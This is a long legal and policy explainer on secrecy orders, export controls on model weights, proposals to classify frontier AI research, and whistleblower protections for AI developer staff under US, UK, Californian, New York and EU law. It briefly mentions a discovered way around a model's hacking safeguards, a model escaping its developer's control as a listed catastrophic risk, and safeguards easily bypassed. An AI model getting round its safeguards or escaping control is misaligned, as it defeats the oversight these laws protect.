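At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received none in 2024 and 18 in 2025.

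An AI developer can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent. Many training methods are easier to protect as trade secrets, because a patent would disclose them to rivals. A developer can also publish first and apply later. Nestor argues that a 2013 change to patent law made secrecy orders less effective by giving inventors more freedom to do this, particularly abroad. If a company publishes a paper in June and files its application in July, an order issued in August would protect little because the paper is already public.

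### Export controls on weights

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, even inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it to her home country. The rule does not treat citizens and permanent residents as foreign. Ding was a permanent resident, so the rule would not have restricted his access to Google's designs, but sending controlled files to China could have been a crime.

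In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list for the first time. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the listing for weights formally ended on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, writes in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule had "never been enforced".

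The Commerce Department can still restrict one company's technology by letter, without public notice. On June 12, 2026, it used this power against Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort customers by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

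A second letter two weeks later exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on June 30.

Commerce's legal basis for treating a customer's access to a model as an export was uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology is transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not adequately cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer sees only the model's answers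 and never its weights.

According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, giving employees direct access to weights probably does count as releasing technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers weights the clearest fit for export law, and warns that controlling them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a model's safety problems. The government's theory therefore has its best chance in court when applied to weights, which is also where it would make foreign researchers hardest to employ.

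As of December 2026, no export-control listing specifically covers model weights, and a developer can generally employ foreign researchers without an export licence. Sending weights to a blacklisted company or a foreign military intelligence service may still require a licence. Export controls do little to stop leaks to the domestic press, because an engineer who gives a training recipe to an American journalist in the United States has not exported anything.

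### Proposals to make frontier research secret

Several proposals since 2024 would go much further. In a March 2024 report for the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for offenders. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the most advanced AI research should move into a government-led project with security clearances and secure facilities. In November, a congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AI that surpasses humans.

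Supporters of classification argue that companies can't defend themselves against a determined foreign state. War on the Rocks (2025) cites a later Gladstone report, which found that attackers could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and compared the leading developers' security to Swiss cheese. Classification would protect secrets more through vetting and monitoring than through longer prison sentences. Ding pasted Google's documents into notes and uploaded them to a personal account, which a properly run classified network would not allow. Still, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin took huge numbers of files out of classified systems.

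The secret work could lose much of its talent, because most foreign researchers would have to leave or wait for special permission. A government can make exceptions, as it did for the Manhattan Project, which relied heavily on scientists born abroad. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find dangerous mistakes. According to Cliffipedia, the human rights advocate Aryeh Neier warned in 1980 that the government could use the born-secret rule to suppress reporting on nuclear accidents. A classified AI project could hide failed safety tests in the same way, and its staff would lose some of the legal protection that private employees have when they report problems. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests secret while publishing the thresholds that trigger a government review. That would show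 developers when the rules apply but would not tell the public whether a model had passed.

A ban on publishing research would also face a constitutional challenge. Scientific papers are plainly speech, and courts presume that stopping speech before publication is unlawful. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

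Much of what a secrecy law would cover is already known. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that in a British government test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for an earlier version of Mythos. According to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a downloadable model within days of the June order and advertised it as available regardless of borders. Keeping the weights of the best American models secret can still delay a rival that lacks the computing power to train its own. The case for classifying general research methods is much weaker, because thousands of people already know them, many of them working outside the United States.

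## How whistleblower law limits criminal and contractual secrecy

Whistleblower laws create protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not punish. A report is protected only if the law covers the person making it, its subject and its recipient. Even then, the protection can be nearly worthless if the whistleblower has only weak remedies when the employer retaliates, for example by firing her.

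An engineer who tells the SEC that her company lied to investors about failed safety tests has a good claim to whistleblower protection. She may have no claim if she gives the same information to a newspaper, or if she tells the SEC only that her company's model is dangerous.

| Law | Who | About what | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence whistleblower rules | Intelligence staff and contractors | Lawbreaking, mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, danger to public health and safety | Managers, inspectors general, congressional intelligence committees | Review inside the executive branch |
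| Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (Britain) | Most workers, but not intelligence staff | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to health, safety or the environment | Employer or regulator; the press under extra conditions | Compensation from an employment tribunal |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of listed and unlisted companies | Securities violations | The SEC, in writing | Reinstatement and double back pay |
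| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly employees of listed companies | Securities violations and some other fraud | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement and back pay |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Any violation of law | A manager or a public body | Damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Employees, contractors and other individuals | A suspected violation of law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims |

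### The authorised channels for classified information

An inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, is normally entitled to receive national defense information. An NSA analyst who reports an unlawful program to the inspector general through the proper channel therefore doesn't break the Espionage Act.

The main whistleblower statute for federal employees excludes intelligence staff, who depend on separate rules. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) traces these rules back to 1998, when Congress created a route for reporting "urgent concerns", such as serious lawbreaking in an intelligence activity or a false statement to Congress. The employee complains to the inspector general, who has 14 days to send a credible complaint to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.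 If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow the head's security instructions.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees a procedure for reporting to Congress but no protection against retaliation. President Obama banned reprisals in a 2012 directive, and Congress wrote the ban into law in 2014. Congress extended similar protection to contractors in 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor, had cited the lack of such protection as a reason for going to the press in 2013.

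The remedies are weak. An employee who loses her job can ask the inspector general to investigate, and can then request a review by a panel of inspectors general from other agencies. ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, says contractors can request this outside review too. But as DeVine explains, the head of the agency must consider the panel's recommendations but can reject them. If the agency withdraws her security clearance, which can end her career in intelligence, the 2014 law gives her no right to sue and courts can't review the decision. The agency can also defend against a reprisal claim by showing that it would probably have done the same thing anyway.

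Senior officials can also delay complaints meant for Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint in late September. In 2022 it gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

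A later complaint took much longer to reach Congress. Filed in May 2025, it alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had restricted access to classified information for political reasons. Eight congressional leaders received it on February 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the complainant still had no instructions on how to contact the committees securely, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). Gabbard had said that her office's top lawyer never told her she had to provide them.

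Newsday (2026) reports that Gabbard's office denied the allegations, denied withholding the complaint, and blamed the delay on a legal review and a government shutdown. The inspector general at the time had found that the main allegation did not appear credible, and her successor said he would probably not have called the complaint urgent. The complaint may have been weak, but the direct route to Congress exists for complaints that an inspector general doubts. In this case, the complaint accused the person responsible for the instructions that the complainant needed.

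According to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), President Trump has also fired nearly 20 inspectors general. An analyst has less reason to report to an inspector general who she thinks could be fired for taking her side. DeVine notes the argument that people who distrust the process may either keep quiet or disclose secrets outside it. If they go to the press, the whistleblower rules do not protect them from dismissal or from prosecution under the Espionage Act.

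### Why British law excludes disclosures that are crimes

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers claim uncapped compensation if an employer dismisses them for making a protected disclosure. Workers must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The Act also voids any contract term, including one in an NDA, that would stop a worker from making such a disclosure.

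Under UK whistleblowing law, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the person commits a crime by making it. An official who gives a journalist damaging defence information breaks the Official Secrets Act 1989 and so loses protection against dismissal, even if the information exposes serious wrongdoing. Because the 1989 Act has no public-interest defence, the official cannot rely on the public interest in an employment claim either. Without the exception, an employer might have to compensate someone imprisoned for the same disclosure.

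Staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have no rights under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, so it could not have helped Katharine Gun in 2003. The Act is only employment law, so even the officials it covers cannot use it as a defence to a criminal charge.

An official who leaks information that the Official Secrets Act 1989 doesn't protect can still win a claim for unfair dismissal. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, told the BBC about failures in the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. She lost her job when her identity came out, but was not prosecuted. In 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that her dismissal was unfair and that it had been reasonable for her to go to the BBC.

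### Rule 21F-17 and the wording of NDAs

Most whistleblower laws take effect only after an employer has punished someone. The SEC can act earlier against companies under Rule 21F-17, which it adopted in 2011 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act's whistleblower programme. The rule forbids "any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, and this includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

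An agreement can break the rule even if the company never enforces it. From 2020 to 2024, about 148 departing employees of the retailer Foot Locker signed severance agreements that allowed them to report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC imposed a $148,000 penalty (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026), while acknowledging that it knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the clause or an employee had stayed silent because of it. This approach is consistent with Prescott and Starr's finding that noncompetes can change what people do even when no court would enforce them.

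A clause that permits reports to the government does not necessarily make an agreement lawful. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), Activision Blizzard's severance agreements allowed employees to report to the government but required them to notify the company if an agency asked them for information. Guggenheim Securities' compliance manual required staff to get approval from the legal or compliance department before contacting a regulator, even though the firm's code of conduct allowed reports. The SEC charged both companies.

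The SEC lists 34 cases about impeding reports between April 2015 and January 2025, including 11 in the year to September 2024. It lists only five about retaliation. A written agreement proves most of an impeding case by itself, whereas a retaliation case depends on why a company fired someone. Penalties have varied widely. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in 2024, while seven companies that the SEC charged together that September paid a combined $3 million, according to the National Law Review.

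The rule also applies to privately held companies. The SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, an energy company, had agreed in September 2023 to pay $225,000 over severance agreements like Foot Locker's. NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* explains that a private company's shares are also securities and so fall under the agency's jurisdiction. The rule therefore covers private AI developers that pay their staff in equity, which is why whistleblowers could invoke it against OpenAI's exit agreements.

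Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so its effect depends on the agency's priorities. The Foot Locker settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025, according to *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise that calculates the penalty at $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, a developer that made 500 departing engineers sign an unlawful clause would pay $500,000, less than many of those engineers might each own in shares. A company that valued their silence could treat the penalty as a minor expense.

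The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. A commentary in the National Law Review points out that the section of law behind it doesn't directly prohibit anyone from impeding communications with the SEC, and that the agency may make only rules that are necessary or appropriate to carry out that section. The reply is that Congress offered people money to encourage them to report, and a contract that takes away the money defeats that purpose. The reply seems the better argument when applied to clauses like Foot Locker's, though a court might find it less convincing for vaguer wording in a training manual.

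### Internal reports and unlisted companies

Many employees take a concern to their manager first, but Dodd-Frank may not protect them from retaliation if they do. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. The SEC now says that an employee must report to the agency in writing before the retaliation happens. An employee who does so can sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

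The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects reports to a supervisor. An employee normally has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation, and can move the case to court if the department doesn't decide within 180 days of the complaint. But the Act applies mainly to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to their contractors.

The two Acts leave a gap for employees of unlisted companies who report fraud only internally. Suppose an engineer at an unlisted AI developer finds that executives gave investors false test results. She tells her manager, and the company fires her the next day. Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't cover her employer, and Dodd-Frank doesn't cover her because she hadn't written to the SEC. If she worked at a listed company such as Google, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably protect her.

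California's Labor Code fills much of this gap. Section 1102.5 applies to all private employers and protects an employee who tells a manager or a public body about what she reasonably believes violates any federal, state or local law. If she is fired, she only has to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, a much heavier burden than an intelligence agency faces.

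Section 1102.5, however, does not apply to an employer's action against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade-secret information. An engineer who reports that her company misled its customers has a strong claim, but if she attaches the training recipe, the company can argue that it fired her for disclosing the recipe.

### Immunity for confidential reports of trade secrets

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 (its opening appears in govinfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions*), a federal provision from 2016, grants immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosures that meet certain conditions. The immunity therefore covers both prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act and a suit by the trade secret's owner.

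For a report to the authorities, there are three conditions:

1. The person must make the disclosure in confidence.
2. The recipient must be a federal, state or local official, whether she reaches the official directly or indirectly, or a lawyer.
3. Her only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A whistleblower can also put a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, so that the public can't read it. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

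Employers must mention this immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations, in any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information. According to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a company that leaves the notice out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal statute. This sanction is mild, since few engineers could pay even the basic damages for a large loss.

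The immunity covers disclosing a secret but not unlawful ways of getting it. An engineer who breaks into a colleague's account to find the test results may still face a computer-crime charge. The statute's wording also refers only to trade-secret law, so a company may try to sue her for breaking her NDA instead. She would then have to argue that public policy bars the claim.

The first major ruling on the immunity, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), disappointed whistleblowers' lawyers. Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents from the office and gave them to his own lawyer after company lawyers had interviewed him about Unum's handling of claims. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade-secret claim. He treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to support with facts, and the record did not yet show what the documents contained or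 whether Loftus would use them only to report a violation. The judge ordered Loftus to return the documents.

If other courts follow *Unum*, the immunity may protect people from liability but not from having to defend a lawsuit. The judge had reason to be cautious, because otherwise anyone caught with boxes of files could hand them to a lawyer and claim immunity. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a drug company's trade-secret claim at an early stage. The former employee had given the files to her lawyer during her own discrimination suit, so her purpose in sharing them was much clearer.

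The outcome of a claim under an NDA often depends on how much the employee took. An engineer who copies one test report is much safer than one who downloads a whole folder and sorts through it later. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the California bank BofI, copied files and reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators, and the bank sued him for breach of confidentiality, among other things. In 2017 a judge let him argue that public policy protected him, but left open whether he had taken more than he reasonably needed. In 2022, seven years after he left the bank, a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own case.

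Stronger whistleblower protection may be justified where outsiders can't inspect a company's technology. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argues that trade secrecy hides bias in companies' algorithms and that whistleblower protection could help expose it. A woman can't know that an algorithm withheld a job advertisement from her because of her sex, but an employee of the company may be able to find out.

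### Whether protections and rewards raise reporting

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, more than either auditors or the SEC. In 82% of the cases where the employee whistleblower was named, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

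Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. One study found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and the False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against it a share of what the government recovers. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because fraud may also be easier for staff to see in health care. The study found no increase in the share of frauds that employees exposed after Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened their protection in 2002, but it had only a couple of years of later data.

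*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, relies on differences in how favourably federal courts had interpreted the False Claims Act, rather than on a comparison between industries. Where the law was more generous to whistleblowers, people filed more suits, the government investigated them for longer and joined more of them, and more ended in settlements. This is evidence against the common objection that rewards mainly attract weak claims.

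Reducing the harm that retaliation does to employees may also encourage reporting. In another 2021 paper, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more workplace-safety complaints after their states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less frightening. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that Dodd-Frank's whistleblower programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22% at companies not already subject to similar state laws. They measured fraud rather than reporting, but the result suggests that executives took the threat of being reported seriously.

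Rewards could in principle weaken people's moral motives for reporting. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2020, in which participants risked small sums rather than their careers. They found that payments increased reporting without substantially weakening other motives.

SEC whistleblower awards are large but uncertain. A whistleblower whose tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $60 million in awards to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, some 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those, it made roughly one award for every 300 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide to the odds, because the awards relate to tips from earlier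 years.

The engineer who faced an expected loss of $38,000 for signing a lawful report would need about a 3% chance of an average award to cover it. A well-documented tip about a large fraud may well have better odds, but a warning about a dangerous product has almost no chance of an award unless the company also broke securities law.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American laws that protect private employees require the employee to suspect a violation. Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank concern securities law, section 1102.5 requires a breach of some law, and section 1833(b) requires a suspected violation. An engineer who warns about a dangerous but lawful release may therefore have no protection under these laws, as under California's Silenced No More Act. She would need to find a legal violation in the same facts, such as a false statement to investors or customers. Legislators have begun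 to write statutes for AI developers partly for this reason.

Government employees have broader protection on this point. An intelligence analyst can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no one has broken the law, though her remedies are much weaker than a Californian engineer's.

Defenders of the narrower rule, which protects only reports of lawbreaking, usually argue that a court can judge whether a company broke the law more easily than whether its product is too dangerous. Employees often disagree about risk, and a company could hardly operate if every engineer who lost an argument over a release could take its secrets to an outsider. But the law can limit reports about risk without excluding them. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act covers reports of a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, requires the worker's belief to be reasonable,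 and sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling a regulator. The Act could therefore protect an engineer in a developer's London office who warns about a lawful release, even though a colleague in San Francisco would be unprotected for giving the same warning.

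## Whistleblower protection at AI developers

AI employees have drawn attention to dangers that involve no illegal conduct. On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

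### What the signatories asked for

The letter argued that AI companies know much more than governments about the risks of their models and have only weak duties to share it. Staff could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they focus on illegal conduct and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried the signatories. They asked companies to make four promises:

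1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

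The last promise is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should use it first, but they wanted staff to be free to go public until then. A company could object that anyone who loses an internal argument can claim that the channels failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. An engineer could then reveal that managers had overruled the safety team without revealing the training recipe. The distinction is harder to apply to a document that explains how a safeguard fails, since both rivals and attackers could use it.

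### California's SB 53

California was the first state to write whistleblower rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

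California's AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An employee who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge should qualify, but a colleague who makes training run faster and comes across the same test results probably doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but late amendments removed them. Narrow coverage limits how many people can take secrets outside the company with legal protection. But because coverage depends on an employee's responsibilities, the company can influence who qualifies through the job descriptions it writes.

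A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53. She can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out the exclusions, which include risks from information people could easily find elsewhere.

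SB 53's threshold excludes some serious dangers. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, by the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025), describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model can plan attacks on critical infrastructure that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to get around. The damage is far below $1 billion, so an employee who warned the state might have no protection under SB 53 unless the attacks could also hurt many people.

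The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be such a danger or violation, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and give officers and directors regular summaries, according to National Law Review.

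Frontier developers may not enter into contracts that prevent these reports. The law, like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, therefore applies even before a company has punished anyone. A covered employee who sues has to show only that her report contributed to the company's action against her, as under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. She can ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

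LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the state penalty for retaliation, which is up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. An employee might therefore risk her career to send a warning that the recipient can do little about.

### New York's broader employment law

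New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower section, but New York's employment law already provides much of the same protection.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no 50-person threshold and isn't limited to people in safety jobs. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, though they must normally try to alert the employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking.

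An engineer in a developer's New York office is therefore better protected when warning about a lawful release than a colleague in San Francisco. The RAISE Act will add to the violations she can report by making it illegal for a developer to hide a safety incident.

Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers in September 2026 to report unsafe or illegal practices, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). They can report anonymously through her office's online portal. The appeal may help workers who did not know that a law written for all employers covers them.

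### The European Union's directive and reporting tool

The EU AI Act extended the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states have written into national law, to cover reports of breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to submit reports and exchange messages with the office anonymously, in any official EU language. Someone who used the tool before August 2026 might have had no protection under the directive if her employer found out.

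The directive's protection is broader than SB 53's in several ways. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and volunteers who learn of a breach through work. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer justifies its action. She is also not liable for disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

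A whistleblower can go to the press if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action, usually within three months. She can go to the press at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers only reports about breaches of law, but the AI Act makes this condition easier to meet. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so hiding a dangerous test result may well be a breach. The AI Office can investigate, and the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general lacks these powers when a danger involves no violation of state law.

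Most people who train frontier models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the EU's AI Office, but if her employer then fired her, she would probably have to rely on California law. The state's SB 53 protects reports to a federal authority but doesn't mention foreign authorities.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect private employees across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and is not limited to frontier developers or people in safety jobs. They could report three kinds of problem:

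- a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The provision on security weaknesses would protect whistleblowers in order to make theft harder. An engineer who tells the government that anyone in the office can copy the model weights helps protect a secret, even if her report embarrasses her employer. The provision might have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI fired him partly over his memo to the board about weak security. It would not have protected him for sending another document to three outside researchers.

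The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Courts applying it have considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. A report based on a general fear that AI will one day escape human control would probably fail this test, but one based on a log in which a model about to be released gives usable instructions for a weapon would have a much better chance. As under the New York law, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists.

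An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law that protects airline workers, and works the same way as California's. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

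The airline law also gives workers only 90 days to complain to the department. The bill adopts that law's procedures without setting another deadline for complaints, so an employee who waits longer might lose her claim, even though the bill allows years to bring a case to court.

The bill would protect reports to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress but, as Bullock and Arnold point out, not disclosures to the press or campaign groups. No contract could waive these rights, so an NDA could not remove an employee's protection for a report to the government, and an arbitration clause could not keep her claim out of court.

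### The bill's fate and the threat to state law

The bill attracted wide support but stalled in the Senate committee that handles labour matters. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

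Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of that year's defence bill in July because they objected to the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). By mid-October the House bill and the Senate committee's version were still separate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The protections were therefore not yet law, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill that month.

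Obernolte, who sponsored the House version of the whistleblower bill, also released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act with Representative Lori Trahan in June 2026. It contains its own whistleblower protections but would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

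Neither draft has become law. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. If Congress overrode state laws, the effect on whistleblowers would depend on the wording. SB 53's protections apply only to frontier developers, so they look more vulnerable than New York's section 740, which covers employers of every kind. An override without strong federal protections could leave some California employees less protected than they are now.

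### Gaps in the bill and objections to it

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI employees, supports the bill but wants changes. Its analysis with a research centre, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), criticises the requirement that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so a company could point to almost any response, such as a new committee, to argue that the employee had nothing to report. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed, which reduces the problem, but she would still have to guess how a court might judge the response.

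The bill also does not explicitly cover equity. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year in salary and $600,000 in shares would lose $2 million if she spent two years out of work after an unlawful dismissal. If a court counted only her salary as back pay, doubling it would give her $1.6 million before interest, $400,000 less than she lost. If it also counted the shares, she would receive $4 million. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly because courts disagree about whether to count unvested shares.

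The bill also does not protect some outside evaluators, who may be the first to see a dangerous result. A researcher at an independent testing organisation usually has a contract with that organisation rather than with the developer. If she reports that the developer hid her findings, the developer could cut off her access even though it never employed her. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Developers might respond by giving outsiders less access, so this change would work best alongside a legal duty to allow testing.

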